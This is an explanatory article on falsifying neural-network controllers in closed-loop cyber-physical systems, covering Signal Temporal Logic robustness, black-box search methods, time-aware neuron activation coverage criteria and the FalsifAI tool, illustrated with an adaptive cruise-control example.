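# Falsification of neural-network controllers guided by their activations and outputs

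## Neural-network controllers and the search for violations

Falsification tests a control system by searching, usually with a program that runs many simulations, for conditions under which the system breaks a stated requirement. Engineers apply it to cars, aircraft, power plants and pacemakers, where software controls a physical process and a mistake can injure people. Increasingly, this software is a neural network, a function made of many small units called neurons, whose numerical settings come from training rather than from an engineer's design. An engineer cannot easily tell from those settings what the network will do in an unusual situation.

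Most falsification methods use only the inputs and outputs of the whole system. When the controller is a neural network, a tester can also record the network's output and the output of every neuron inside it, and compute how sensitive those outputs are to the inputs. A newer family of methods uses this information to choose the next test, in the hope of reaching a failure sooner, and sometimes to work out which part of the network caused the failure.

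### The closed loop

A neural-network controller runs in a closed loop with a physical system, which engineers call the plant. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) define this loop in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*. At each time t, the controller takes in an external signal u(t) and the plant's current state y(t), and computes a control action c(t). The plant's state then changes depending on y(t) and c(t), and the new state goes back to the controller. The tester can set only the initial state and the external signal over time, which together make up the test input.

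Adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, is a common example. *Benchmarks*, a web page documenting four test systems, describes a version in which the controller receives the distance to the lead car, the relative speed of the two cars and the follower's own speed, and outputs the follower's acceleration. The external signal is the lead car's acceleration. The simulation comes from MathWorks, which makes Simulink, a block-diagram environment that much of industry uses to model control systems.

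The networks are small. Lyu and colleagues' two cruise controllers have four hidden layers of ten neurons and three hidden layers of fifteen, respectively. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation at that time step. Engineers obtain the weights and biases in one of two ways. In supervised learning, they record runs of an existing controller and train the network to imitate it. In reinforcement learning, the network controls the simulated plant by trial and error, and training adjusts it towards actions that earn a higher reward.

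A tester of an image classifier can compare each output with the correct label, but Lyu and colleagues point out that a controller's outputs have no such labels. Nobody can tell whether a gentle deceleration at 12.3 seconds is right without seeing what the cars do afterwards. They also observe that a failure often comes from a sequence of control actions over an interval rather than from a single action.

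Suppose the cruise controller must keep a distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's own speed, and it commands 1 m/s² too much acceleration for one 0.1-second time step. Ignoring the delay between command and motion, the car ends up 0.1 m/s too fast and loses about 0.15 metres of its safety margin, nearly all of it because the required distance has grown. The controller can correct this at the next step. If the same error lasts three seconds, the car ends up 3 m/s too fast and loses 8.7 metres of margin, because the required distance has grown by 4.2 metres and the car has travelled 4.5 metres farther than it should have. No single command caused this loss, so testers judge the closed loop as a whole, by what the plant does over time.

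### Stating the requirement: Signal Temporal Logic and robustness

To search for failures automatically, a tester needs a requirement that a program can check. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for this purpose. Its formulas start from comparisons between measured quantities, join them with "and", "or" and "not", and add the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window. The main cruise-control requirement, with d for the distance between the cars and v for the follower's own speed, is:

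> always, from 0 to 50 s: d ≥ 10 + 1.4 × v and v ≤ 30

Read as ordinary logic, the formula is either true or false of a simulation. That is too little to guide a search, because a car that keeps a hundred metres of spare distance and a car that escapes a violation by centimetres both count as "true". Robustness replaces the yes or no with a number. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, who credit the idea to earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas and by Fages and Rizk, build it up from the parts of the formula:

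- A comparison has its margin as its value. For d ≥ 10 + 1.4 × v this is d − 10 − 1.4 × v, and for v ≤ 30 it is 30 − v.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in the time window, "eventually" the highest.
- "A until B" takes, for each moment in the window, the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value up to then, and keeps the highest of the results.

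For the cruise controller this gives

> robustness = the lowest value, over all t from 0 to 50 s, of min(d − 10 − 1.4 × v, 30 − v)

When the distance is 40 metres and the speed is 20 m/s, the distance margin is 40 − 10 − 28 = 2 and the speed margin is 30 − 20 = 10, so the value is min(2, 10) = 2. At 36 metres and 19 m/s, the margins are 36 − 10 − 26.6 = −0.6 and 30 − 19 = 11, so the value is −0.6. The follower is slower but too close. Because "always" takes the lowest value over the simulation, a simulation that contains both moments has a robustness of −0.6 or lower and is a violation.

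The time operators can also express recovery. Another cruise-control requirement on the *Benchmarks* page is that whenever the distance d falls below 12 + 1.4 × v during the first 45 seconds, it must rise back to that level within 5 seconds. Under the rules above, each moment in those 45 seconds is assigned the largest value of d − 12 − 1.4 × v over the following five seconds, and the robustness of the formula is the smallest of these values. The requirement therefore allows a dip of three seconds but not one of six.

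Donzé and colleagues prove two properties that make robustness trustworthy. First, a positive robustness means that the simulation satisfies the formula and a negative one means that it violates it, while a value of exactly zero is inconclusive. Second, if a simulation has a robustness of 2, any other simulation whose signals differ from its signals by less than 2 at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the cruise example the signals are the two margins, so either could be off by any amount less than 2 throughout the drive without causing a violation. Their algorithm computes robustness in time proportional to the length of the recorded signal, so most searches spend most of their computing time on simulation.

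### The black-box falsification loop

Once robustness is defined, searching for a failure becomes a minimisation problem. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) states the problem in its usual form, which is to find the permitted initial state and external signals whose simulation has the lowest robustness. The search does not have to reach the minimum, because any robustness below zero is a violation.

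A signal over time has infinitely many values, so testers describe it by a short list of control points and fill in the rest by a fixed rule. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake reduce the test input to ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car's speed peaks just under the limit during those 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21. A true-or-false check would pass the first test without showing how close it came to a violation.

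For the cruise controller, a tester might cut the 50 seconds into ten pieces and hold the lead car's acceleration constant within each, giving ten control points. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, warn that too many control points make the search space large and slow the optimiser, while too few may exclude the signal shape that causes the failure.

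The search itself is a short loop. In the form that Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, set out, it goes:

1. Propose a test input, using the list of earlier test inputs and their robustness.
2. Simulate the closed loop with it.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting signals.
4. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the violation. Otherwise add the result to the list and go back to step 1, until the budget of simulations runs out.

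Search methods differ mainly in step 1. Random sampling draws each test input independently from the permitted range, without using the list. It therefore can't use a near miss to choose the next input, though it also avoids getting stuck near one.

Hill climbing starts from one test input, changes it slightly (say, by making the lead car brake harder between 20 and 25 seconds) and moves to the changed version if its robustness is lower. The method keeps its traditional name even though the search here is for lower values. It makes quick progress where small changes have steady effects, and it stops at the first point where no small change lowers the robustness.

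Simulated annealing is hill climbing that sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction. In its standard form, it accepts a change that raises robustness by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The "temperature" T falls during the search, so the search explores widely at first and settles later. For example, a step that raises robustness by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 1 and less than a 1% chance at T = 0.1.

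Two toolboxes made this loop widely available. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that joins a random sampler, the Simulink simulator and a robustness analyser. If time runs out before the tool finds a violation, it returns the least robust simulation so far, which a developer can study or use to refocus the search. Breach, in which Donzé and colleagues implemented their algorithm, offers a similar framework, but Deshmukh and colleagues report that it relied on a different optimiser, the Nelder–Mead method. Both toolboxes have descendants in current use. The entrants in the yearly competition for falsification tools, documented in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), included ForeSee, which builds on Breach, and the Python version of S-TaLiRo.

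None of the four steps requires knowledge of what happens inside the system. This makes the black-box approach very practical, because it works on components whose suppliers keep the design secret and on programs too complicated for a tractable formal model. Its drawback is the number of simulations it needs. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems through the Lens of Synthesized Proxy Programs*, name the many test executions as one of the main obstacles to falsifying systems with AI controllers.

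### Why a search stalls, and what a failed search means

Robustness is hard to minimise because it is not smooth. The nested minimum and maximum operations produce kinks, and the plant adds other irregularities. Three problems come up repeatedly, and all of them can occur in the cruise example.

Flat regions in the robustness give a search no direction. Suppose every simulation starts at a distance of 40 metres and a speed of 20 m/s. The value at time zero is 2, so no test can score higher than 2, and every lead-car signal that keeps the later values above 2 scores exactly 2. Gentle braking and no braking then get the same score, although gentle braking is closer to causing a violation. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a harsher version, in which outputs depend on internal yes-or-no conditions and the robustness has wide plateaus with a few narrow valleys.

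Local minima can stop a search too early. The cruise requirement has two parts, and a test can violate either. A lead car that speeds away may draw the follower towards the speed limit of 30, while one that brakes hard reduces the distance between them. Once a search has reduced the speed margin to 0.5, every small change may make the result worse, even if a violation through hard braking exists elsewhere. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, treat this as a trade-off between exploring promising regions further and trying unsampled ones. Their tree search picks a region of test inputs, and hill climbing searches within it. Deshmukh and colleagues rely on random restarts and on occasionally accepting a worse neighbour.

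The third difficulty is that one part of a requirement can hide another, which Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini call the scale problem. Their example is the rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. The engine's margin can run into the thousands and the speed's margin into the tens, so taking the larger of the two tends to hide the speed's effect on the result. In the cruise example, the effect depends on the units. With margins of 2 metres and 10 m/s, the distance sets the robustness at 2. If the distance is measured in centimetres, its margin becomes 200, the robustness becomes 10, and a small change in distance no longer affects it. Changing the units can therefore alter how the robustness guides the search, even though its sign stays the same.

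For these reasons, a search that ends without a violation does not prove that the system is safe. *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) tests a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. The pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. Uniform random sampling found no violation in 50 runs of about 600 simulations each, and neither did simulated annealing. When combined with a local search that follows gradients, both methods found a violation in all 50 runs, after an average of 87 simulations for random sampling and 62 for simulated annealing. The condenser is still hard for black-box tools. In the 2026 competition, no entrant that reported results on it found a violation.

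More computing time does not remove the difficulty in principle, because closed loops like these are hybrid systems, which mix continuous physics with discrete switching. Deshmukh and colleagues note that even for simple hybrid systems, no general algorithm can decide whether a requirement always holds. When a search finds no violation, some tools attach a statistical bound to the result, and Khandait and colleagues consider the bound most valuable in this case. One simulation with negative robustness is enough to show, without statistics, that the simulated system can fail, though engineers still have to check that the real plant behaves like the simulated one.

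### What a tester may be able to see

The condenser experiment required more information than inputs and outputs. How much a tester can see depends on who built the controller and the form it is delivered in. The table lists the kinds of information a tester might have about the cruise controller with four layers of ten neurons.

| Information | In the cruise-control example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
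| System inputs and outputs | The lead car's acceleration; the positions and speeds of both cars | Black-box |
| Controller outputs | The acceleration command at every time step | Grey-box |
| Activations | The output of each of the 40 hidden neurons at every time step | Grey-box |
| Gradients | How much the command would change if the distance, the relative speed or the own speed changed slightly | Grey-box |
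| Weights | Every weight and bias, and so the whole network | White-box |

Someone who has the controller's weights and network structure can compute its output, activations and gradients for any input, but not how the plant will respond. To know how harder braking by the lead car at 10 seconds would change the distance at 30 seconds, a tester must trace the effect through both the controller and the car's motion at every step in between. Yaghoubi and Fainekos estimate such effects using linear approximations of the whole closed loop, which they get from Simulink along a simulation. They call their method grey-box because it needs neither the equations of the plant nor the structure of the network.

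Activations are easier to obtain, since the tester only has to log them while the simulation runs. Lyu and colleagues store them as a table with one row per neuron and one column per time step. For the 40-neuron cruise controller and a time step of 0.1 seconds, a 50-second drive fills about 20,000 cells, while the test input takes ten numbers and the robustness takes one. To use such a table, a search needs a rule that condenses each row, such as whether a neuron's output exceeded a threshold at any time during the drive. With such a rule, a tester can also measure activation coverage, the share of neurons that have met the rule's condition in at least one test so far. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), FalsifAI was the first tool to use activation coverage to steer falsification of neural controllers.

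## Recording how neurons behave over time

Engineers who test ordinary software often measure which lines of a program their tests have run, because a bug in a line that no test runs stays hidden. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) adapted this idea to neural networks by counting activated neurons instead of lines. Lines of code are a poor measure for a network because its code performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, while its behaviour depends on the learned weights. For most of the networks Pei and colleagues examined, a single randomly picked input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

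### Neuron coverage for single inputs

A neuron counts as active for an input if its output exceeds a threshold, for example 0. Neuron coverage is then a simple share:

> neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one test input) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

In an illustration with eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five of them at threshold 0, so the coverage is 5/8 = 0.625. The formula printed in the paper counts a neuron as covered only if every input activates it, while the text and the algorithm require at least one input to do so. Under the printed formula, adding tests could lower the coverage but never raise it.

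Pei and colleagues treat a high output as a sign that a neuron is involved, because a neuron with a low output has little influence on the next layer and one with an output of zero has none. This reasoning fits neurons whose output is never negative, but it fits less well for neurons that use the common tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. A neuron that outputs −0.9 influences the next layer as strongly as one that outputs 0.9, yet it does not count as active at a threshold of 0.

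DeepXplore changes an input step by step to make similar networks disagree about it and to push inactive neurons over the threshold. Its tests reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and they exposed thousands of errors. For example, a driving network turned towards a guardrail after the image was darkened slightly. But because DeepXplore searched for disagreement and coverage together, it is unclear from these results whether coverage helped to find the errors.

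Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues later questioned the assumption that higher coverage makes a better set of tests, in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, they found that raising coverage may make test inputs less natural. The survey also describes a 2019 study by Li and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and misclassification of natural inputs. They attributed the success of high-coverage tests mainly to generators constructing inputs to cause errors. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which process each input separately.

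### Why a controller needs a measure with time in it

The cruise controller runs 500 times in a 50-second drive, once every 0.1 seconds. Applying DeepXplore's definition of coverage to each run separately would ignore how long a neuron stays above the threshold and the order of its values. A neuron would count as covered if it crossed the threshold at any step, whether it stayed above it for 0.1 seconds or for three seconds. Yet an acceleration error lasting 0.1 seconds reduces the car's safety margin by centimetres, while one lasting three seconds reduces it by metres. A rising output and a falling one could also get the same score.

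Such a plain count can also get close to its maximum, which leaves little room to tell further runs apart. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations of two networks that learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. The car has to rock back and forth to gain momentum and has at most 200 time steps to reach the top. During training, cumulative coverage averaged 95% in one network and 86% in the other. In later tests, the first network reached the top in 42% of episodes and the second in 77%. The correlation between the coverage at individual steps and the reward was −0.06 for the first network and −0.56 for the second. Two networks on one task are not enough to establish how coverage relates to success.

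In *FalsifAI* (2023), Zhang, Lyu and their co-authors argue that robustness depends only on the system's output, so it does not measure whether the tests have explored what the network does internally over many consecutive runs. They propose eight activation criteria that take time into account and use them to guide falsification, the search for violations. The same group had introduced four such criteria in a shorter paper, *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*.

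### The eight criteria

Each criterion is a yes-or-no condition on one neuron during one simulation. Let a(t) be the neuron's activation at time t, and let the simulation run from 0 to T. Each criterion uses up to two of the settings h (a threshold), Δ (a time interval) and k (a rank).

| Criterion | A neuron meets it if |
|---|---|
| Instant | a(t) > h for some t in [0, T] |
| Instant top-k | for some t in [0, T], a(t) is among the k highest activations in the neuron's layer |
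| Persistent | for some t in [0, T − Δ], a(s) > h at every s in [t, t + Δ] |
| Persistent top-k | for some t in [0, T − Δ], a(s) is among the k highest in the layer at every s in [t, t + Δ] |
| Positive change | for some t in [0, T − Δ], there are times t₁ < t₂ in [t, t + Δ] with a(t₂) − a(t₁) > h |
| Negative change | for some t in [0, T − Δ], there are times t₁ < t₂ in [t, t + Δ] with a(t₁) − a(t₂) > h |
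| Monotonic increase | for some t in [0, T − Δ], a(t₂) > a(t₁) for all t₁ < t₂ in [t, t + Δ] |
| Monotonic decrease | for some t in [0, T − Δ], a(t₂) < a(t₁) for all t₁ < t₂ in [t, t + Δ] |

The definitions follow Lyu and colleagues, who adapted the criteria to find the neurons responsible for a failure. Their names for the criteria differ slightly from the original ones. A poster on *FalsifAI* by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues uses "timed" where Lyu and colleagues use "persistent", and both use "differential" where the table has "change". The original names also end in "coverage" rather than "activation", because *FalsifAI* used the criteria to measure coverage.

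The instant criterion applies DeepXplore's rule to every time step of a simulation. The top-k criteria extend a measure from DeepGauge, a 2018 collection of coverage measures for single inputs. They compare a neuron only with others in its layer, so they still work when one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's and a shared threshold would be awkward. But a neuron with a tiny output can rank first if the other outputs in its layer are even smaller.

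Lyu and colleagues link the patterns of neuron activity over time to kinds of control. A neuron that stays active may contribute to a steady command, such as holding the brake, while one whose output changes quickly may contribute to a short correction. These links motivate the criteria, but the formulas do not guarantee them. A neuron's output can rise sharply and barely affect the command if its outgoing weights are close to zero.

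A neuron that meets the persistent criterion also meets the instant one at the same threshold. If outputs are never negative, a neuron that meets either change criterion also meets the instant criterion, because an output cannot rise or fall by more than h without being above h at one end of the change. A neuron whose output stays constant above h meets the instant criterion but neither change criterion.

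### Three neurons worked by hand

Consider a layer of three neurons, A, B and C, whose activations a tester records every 0.5 seconds. The threshold is 0.5 and the interval is 1 second, so every interval contains three samples.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Neuron B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
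| Neuron C | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Neuron A meets the instant criterion at 1.0 seconds, when its output is 0.7. It fails the persistent criterion because its output exceeds 0.5 at only two samples in a row, and a full second requires three. It meets the positive-change criterion because its output rises by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7, within the first second. Its largest fall, from 0.8 to 0.4, is too small to meet the negative-change criterion.

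The first three samples of A (0.1, 0.3 and 0.7) satisfy monotonic increase. The last three (0.8, 0.4 and 0.4) don't satisfy monotonic decrease, because the definition requires every later value to be lower and the final two are equal.

B stays at 0.6, so it meets the instant and persistent criteria but none of the four that involve change. C never reaches the threshold. It gains only 0.04 in a second, but it still meets the monotonic increase criterion, which sets no minimum rise.

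For the top-k criteria, the tester ranks the three outputs at each sample. B is highest at 0 and 0.5 seconds, A at 1.0 and 1.5, and B again at 2.0 and 2.5. Both meet instant top-1, but neither is highest for three samples in a row, so no neuron meets persistent top-1. C meets instant top-2 only because of its first sample, where its output is 0.20 and A's is 0.1. A is in the top two from 0.5 seconds onwards and B throughout, so both meet persistent top-2.

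### From one simulation to a set of tests

Activation coverage is the share of neurons that meet a criterion in at least one test. Adding a test never lowers it, and raises it only if the new test makes a neuron meet the criterion for the first time. In the three-neuron layer, suppose a second test produces the same values for B and C but reverses A's values to 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1. The output of A now drops by 0.6 within the last second, and it also falls steadily from 0.8 through 0.7 to 0.3.

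| Criterion | Met in test 1 | Met in test 2 | Coverage after test 1 | Coverage after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | A, B | A, B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Persistent | B | B | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Positive change | A | none | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Negative change | none | A | 0 | 1/3 |
| Monotonic increase | A, C | C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Monotonic decrease | none | A | 0 | 1/3 |

The second test adds nothing to instant coverage, but it is new under the negative-change and monotonic-decrease criteria because no neuron's activation had shown a large or steady fall before. The choice of criterion therefore affects which tests a search keeps, and a tester has to choose which kind of novelty to look for.

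Similar measures exist for recurrent networks, whose memory makes the order of inputs matter. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes TESTRNN, a 2022 testing method with a measure that checks whether the value of a memory component changes by more than a threshold between adjacent time steps. This resembles a change criterion with an interval of one step.

### Settings that make a criterion trivial or unreachable

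Coverage can guide a search only while some neurons have met the criterion and others still could. An unsuitable setting leaves one of these groups empty. For example, the output of a sigmoid neuron always lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0, every such neuron meets the instant and persistent criteria in the first simulation and coverage is 100% from then on, while at a threshold of 1 no neuron can meet them and coverage stays at zero.

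To avoid such extremes, Lyu and colleagues run their tests, record the lowest and highest neuron outputs, and choose a threshold within that range. They tried thresholds at 0%, 5% and 10% of the range, since few neurons produce outputs much higher than that. If outputs ranged from 0 to 4, the thresholds would be 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

For the change criteria, however, h is the size of a rise or fall rather than a level. If the lowest output is 0, the 0% setting counts any rise as a positive change. If the lowest output is −1, as it can be with tanh, the same setting makes h equal to −1, and even a constant neuron qualifies because its change of zero is greater than −1. The range of outputs is therefore an unsafe basis for choosing h in the change criteria when neuron outputs can be negative. It would be better to use the sizes of the rises and falls in the recorded activations.

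A longer interval makes the persistent and monotonic criteria harder to meet, because the pattern has to last longer, but makes the change criteria easier to meet, because the output has more time to change. Neuron A shows both effects when the interval shrinks from 1 second to 0.5. It now meets the persistent criterion with 0.7 and 0.8, and monotonic decrease with the drop from 0.8 to 0.4. It no longer meets positive change, because its largest rise between neighbouring samples is 0.4.

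Lyu and colleagues tried intervals of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds, because the plants they tested change their behaviour within about a second. An interval far shorter than the plant's response would pick up flickers that barely affect the plant, and one longer than the simulation could never fit within it. The sampling rate also matters. At a time step of 0.1 seconds, a one-second monotonic increase requires eleven samples, each higher than the one before, and a single tie or dip breaks it. If the same signal is recorded every half-second, the increase requires only three samples.

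Setting k to the number of neurons in a layer makes top-k coverage trivial, because every neuron is then always in the top k. Smaller values still guarantee some instant top-k coverage, since k neurons must be in the top k at every moment. With k = 3 and layers of ten neurons, the first time step of the first test already yields 30%. Persistent top-k coverage has no such minimum, as the three-neuron example with k = 1 showed. Lyu and colleagues tried k from 1 to 3 for layers of five neurons, 2 to 4 for layers of ten and 3 to 5 for layers of fifteen, so the smallest k was always a fifth of the layer size.

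They inserted faults into 716 controllers and measured how well each setting helped to locate the altered neurons. The lowest threshold worked best for all four criteria that use one. The shortest interval was best for the persistent, negative-change and both monotonic criteria, while persistent top-k did best with 1 second and positive change with 1.5 seconds. The smallest k was best for instant top-k, and the middle value was best for persistent top-k.

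Lyu and colleagues suggest that long intervals make criteria too strict. This explanation fits the persistent and monotonic criteria. Longer intervals make the change criteria less strict, which may explain why positive change did best with the longest interval. But negative change also becomes less strict with longer intervals and did best with the shortest, so strictness cannot be the whole explanation. The best settings for finding faulty neurons may also be wrong for guiding a search. With a very low threshold, most neurons meet the instant criterion early, leaving the search little coverage to gain.

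### How much data the recording produces

The networks in these experiments produce little data. One drive with the 40-neuron cruise controller produces roughly 20,000 numbers, which take up 160 kilobytes at eight bytes each. A set of 100 tests, the number Lyu and colleagues used for each system and requirement, takes up 16 megabytes, and a search with 1,000 simulations takes up 160 megabytes. The eight controllers in their main comparison have between 15 and 60 neurons, so each would need at most 1.5 times as much storage for drives of the same length.

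Recording activations takes far more storage for networks that process camera images. Pei and colleagues count between 844 and 1,560 neurons in their three driving networks and 94,059 in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. If each network ran 500 times per simulation, the largest driving network would produce about 6 megabytes of activations and ResNet50 about 376 megabytes. A thousand simulations with ResNet50 would take up 376 gigabytes.

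A tester can avoid storing all this by checking the criteria while the simulation runs. The instant criterion needs one yes-or-no entry per neuron, and the persistent criterion needs a counter of consecutive steps above the threshold. The monotonic criteria need a counter and the previous value. The change criteria need the samples from the current interval, which are eleven numbers per neuron for a one-second interval with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The top-k criteria require ranking each layer's outputs at every step, and the persistent version also needs a counter.

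Not storing the full table saves space, but the tester must then fix the threshold, interval and k before the first simulation and repeat the simulations to try other values. With the full table on disk, the tester can try a new setting by processing the recorded numbers again. For a controller with a few dozen neurons, storing everything is usually the better choice.

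## Steering the search by activation coverage

FalsifAI uses activation coverage to choose where to start searching for low robustness. It starts from test inputs that made neurons behave in a way no earlier test had, whereas a black-box search usually starts from random test inputs or from those with the lowest robustness so far. The search still minimises robustness and succeeds only when it finds a violation.

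### Two nested loops

Lyu's *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the tool as an outer loop for exploration and an inner loop for exploitation. The outer loop searches for test inputs that raise coverage. The inner loop searches near such an input for a violation by minimising robustness, as an ordinary falsification tool would. Zhang and colleagues connect the loops with a queue of candidate signals. The tool takes a signal from the queue, generates new signals from it, simulates them, and measures their coverage and robustness.

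For a single activation criterion, a simplified version looks like this:

```
queue   = a few random test inputs
covered = neurons that meet the criterion in their simulations

while the budget allows more simulations:
    S0 = remove the next test input from the queue
         (if the queue is empty, draw a random one)
    for each of several variations S of S0:        # outer loop
        simulate the closed loop with S
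        if robustness < 0: report S and stop
        new = neurons that meet the criterion with S
              and are not yet in covered
        if new is not empty:
            add new to covered
            add S to the end of the queue
            minimise robustness, starting from S,
            for a limited number of simulations    # inner loop
            if robustness < 0: report the violation and stop

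report the lowest robustness and the final coverage
```

Zhang and colleagues' public code follows the same division, with a queue, a separate file for each of the eight criteria, and a routine that calculates robustness with Breach. The user chooses the input ranges and the optimisation method. Because FalsifAI scores simulations with Breach's own routine, any advantage over Breach must come from how it chooses test inputs.

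Coverage can supply only a limited number of starting points, because each new queue entry must make at least one more neuron meet the criterion. A controller with 40 hidden neurons therefore allows at most 40 new entries, and in practice fewer, since one drive often covers several neurons at once. After coverage stops rising, the search has to continue from random inputs or switch to another criterion.

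### Three rounds on the cruise controller

Suppose a tester uses the positive-change criterion, which a neuron meets if its output rises by more than a threshold within a short interval. Ten control points set the lead car's acceleration for five seconds each. Every drive starts at a distance of 40 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, so the robustness cannot exceed 2. The coverage and robustness values below are invented to show the mechanism.

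The queue starts with one test input, in which the lead car keeps a constant speed. This input's robustness is 2, and six of the 40 neurons meet the criterion, so the coverage is 15%.

In the first round, the program tries two variations of this drive. In one, the lead car accelerates gently between 10 and 15 seconds. The robustness stays at 2 and no new neuron meets the criterion, so the program drops the variation. In the other, the lead car brakes at 1 m/s² during the same five seconds. This reduces the follower's margin from 6 metres to 4, which is still more than the 2 metres at the start of the drive, so the robustness is again 2. But five more neurons meet the criterion, and coverage rises to 11/40, or 27.5%. The program therefore adds the braking drive to the queue and starts the inner loop from it. Slightly harder or longer braking still gives a robustness of 2, so hill climbing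 finds no direction to move in and uses up its simulations.

The second round starts from the braking drive. One variation doubles the braking to 2 m/s². This lowers the robustness to 1.1, but the same neurons respond, so the program drops the variation. In another variation, the lead car speeds up again between 15 and 20 seconds. The robustness is 1.6, and three more neurons meet the criterion, which raises coverage to 35%. Starting from this drive, hill climbing lowers the robustness to 0.4 and then stops at a local minimum.

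In the third round, the program adds a second braking phase between 20 and 25 seconds, while the follower is still speeding up. Two more neurons meet the criterion, which brings coverage to 40%. The robustness is 0.8. Hill climbing then makes the second braking phase harder, and the robustness falls to 0.3 and then to −0.2, which the program reports as a violation.

In the first round, the constant-speed drive and both variations had a robustness of 2, so robustness alone could not have separated them. Coverage did separate them, and the program kept the one that led towards the violation. Coverage was a poor guide in the second round, when the program dropped a drive with a robustness of 1.1 and kept one with 1.6. A search that followed robustness would have kept the first of these and might have found a violation sooner. The criterion also counts all new activity equally. If the gentle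 acceleration in the first round had raised a neuron's output enough, the program would have run an inner loop on a drive in which the cars were moving apart.

### How often FalsifAI finds a violation

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on three systems with six requirements and 18 neural controllers of different sizes. One system is adaptive cruise control, another regulates an engine's fuel supply, and the third is a power converter that changes one direct-current voltage into another. Because each search involves chance, they repeated it 30 times and counted the runs that found a violation. The evaluation took more than 12,000 runs in total.

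In tests of six controllers against the first cruise-control requirement, FalsifAI significantly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo, whose results the paper plots together. Zhang and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the method with four criteria in preliminary cruise-control experiments, and found violations more often when the search considered coverage.

A success count out of 30 runs is fairly imprecise. If two methods each have a 50% chance of finding a violation in a run, their counts will still differ by five or more in about a quarter of comparisons. The large gaps between FalsifAI and the two tools on several controllers are therefore good evidence of a real difference, but a small gap on one controller would not be.

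All three systems have small state spaces and simple sensor inputs, and the neural controllers seem to be trained to imitate conventional ones. Zhang and colleagues' published code contains training data for each system, a cruise-control model with a conventional predictive controller, and a converter model with a standard feedback controller. A network that learned by trial and error may use its neurons quite differently, so the success rates may not apply to it.

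Zhang and colleagues also examined the overhead and concluded that FalsifAI works effectively for controllers of different sizes. Checking the instant criterion for one drive with the 40-neuron controller takes about 20,000 comparisons, which is far less than a second's work for a modern processor. The simulations themselves probably take more time. Each outer-loop simulation that leads to no new activity leaves one fewer for the inner loop to use to lower robustness. In the example, the first round used its whole inner loop on a drive that hill climbing could not improve.

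### Coverage of the input space as a rival guide

FalsifAI outperforms Breach and S-TaLiRo, but not necessarily because it records neuron activations. Unlike those tools, it also repeatedly restarts the search from new kinds of test inputs, and the restarts alone might account for the improvement.

To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues included a version that follows coverage of the input space and ignores the controller's neurons. In a simple form of input coverage, a tester divides the range of each control point into bands, treats each combination of bands as a cell, and counts the cells that the tests have visited. A test in which the lead car brakes gently and one in which it brakes hard may then fall into different cells even if both activate the same neurons.

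The number of cells grows quickly with the number of control points. Three bands for each of ten control points give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. After 1,000 simulations, a random test input has less than a 2% chance of landing in a cell that an earlier test has visited, so nearly every input counts as new and the measure barely helps choose between inputs. Using two bands per control point gives 1,024 cells, which makes the measure more selective but doesn't distinguish mild braking from hard braking. Activation coverage avoids this growth because it counts neurons, and it ignores differences between test inputs when those differences barely affect the controller's response.

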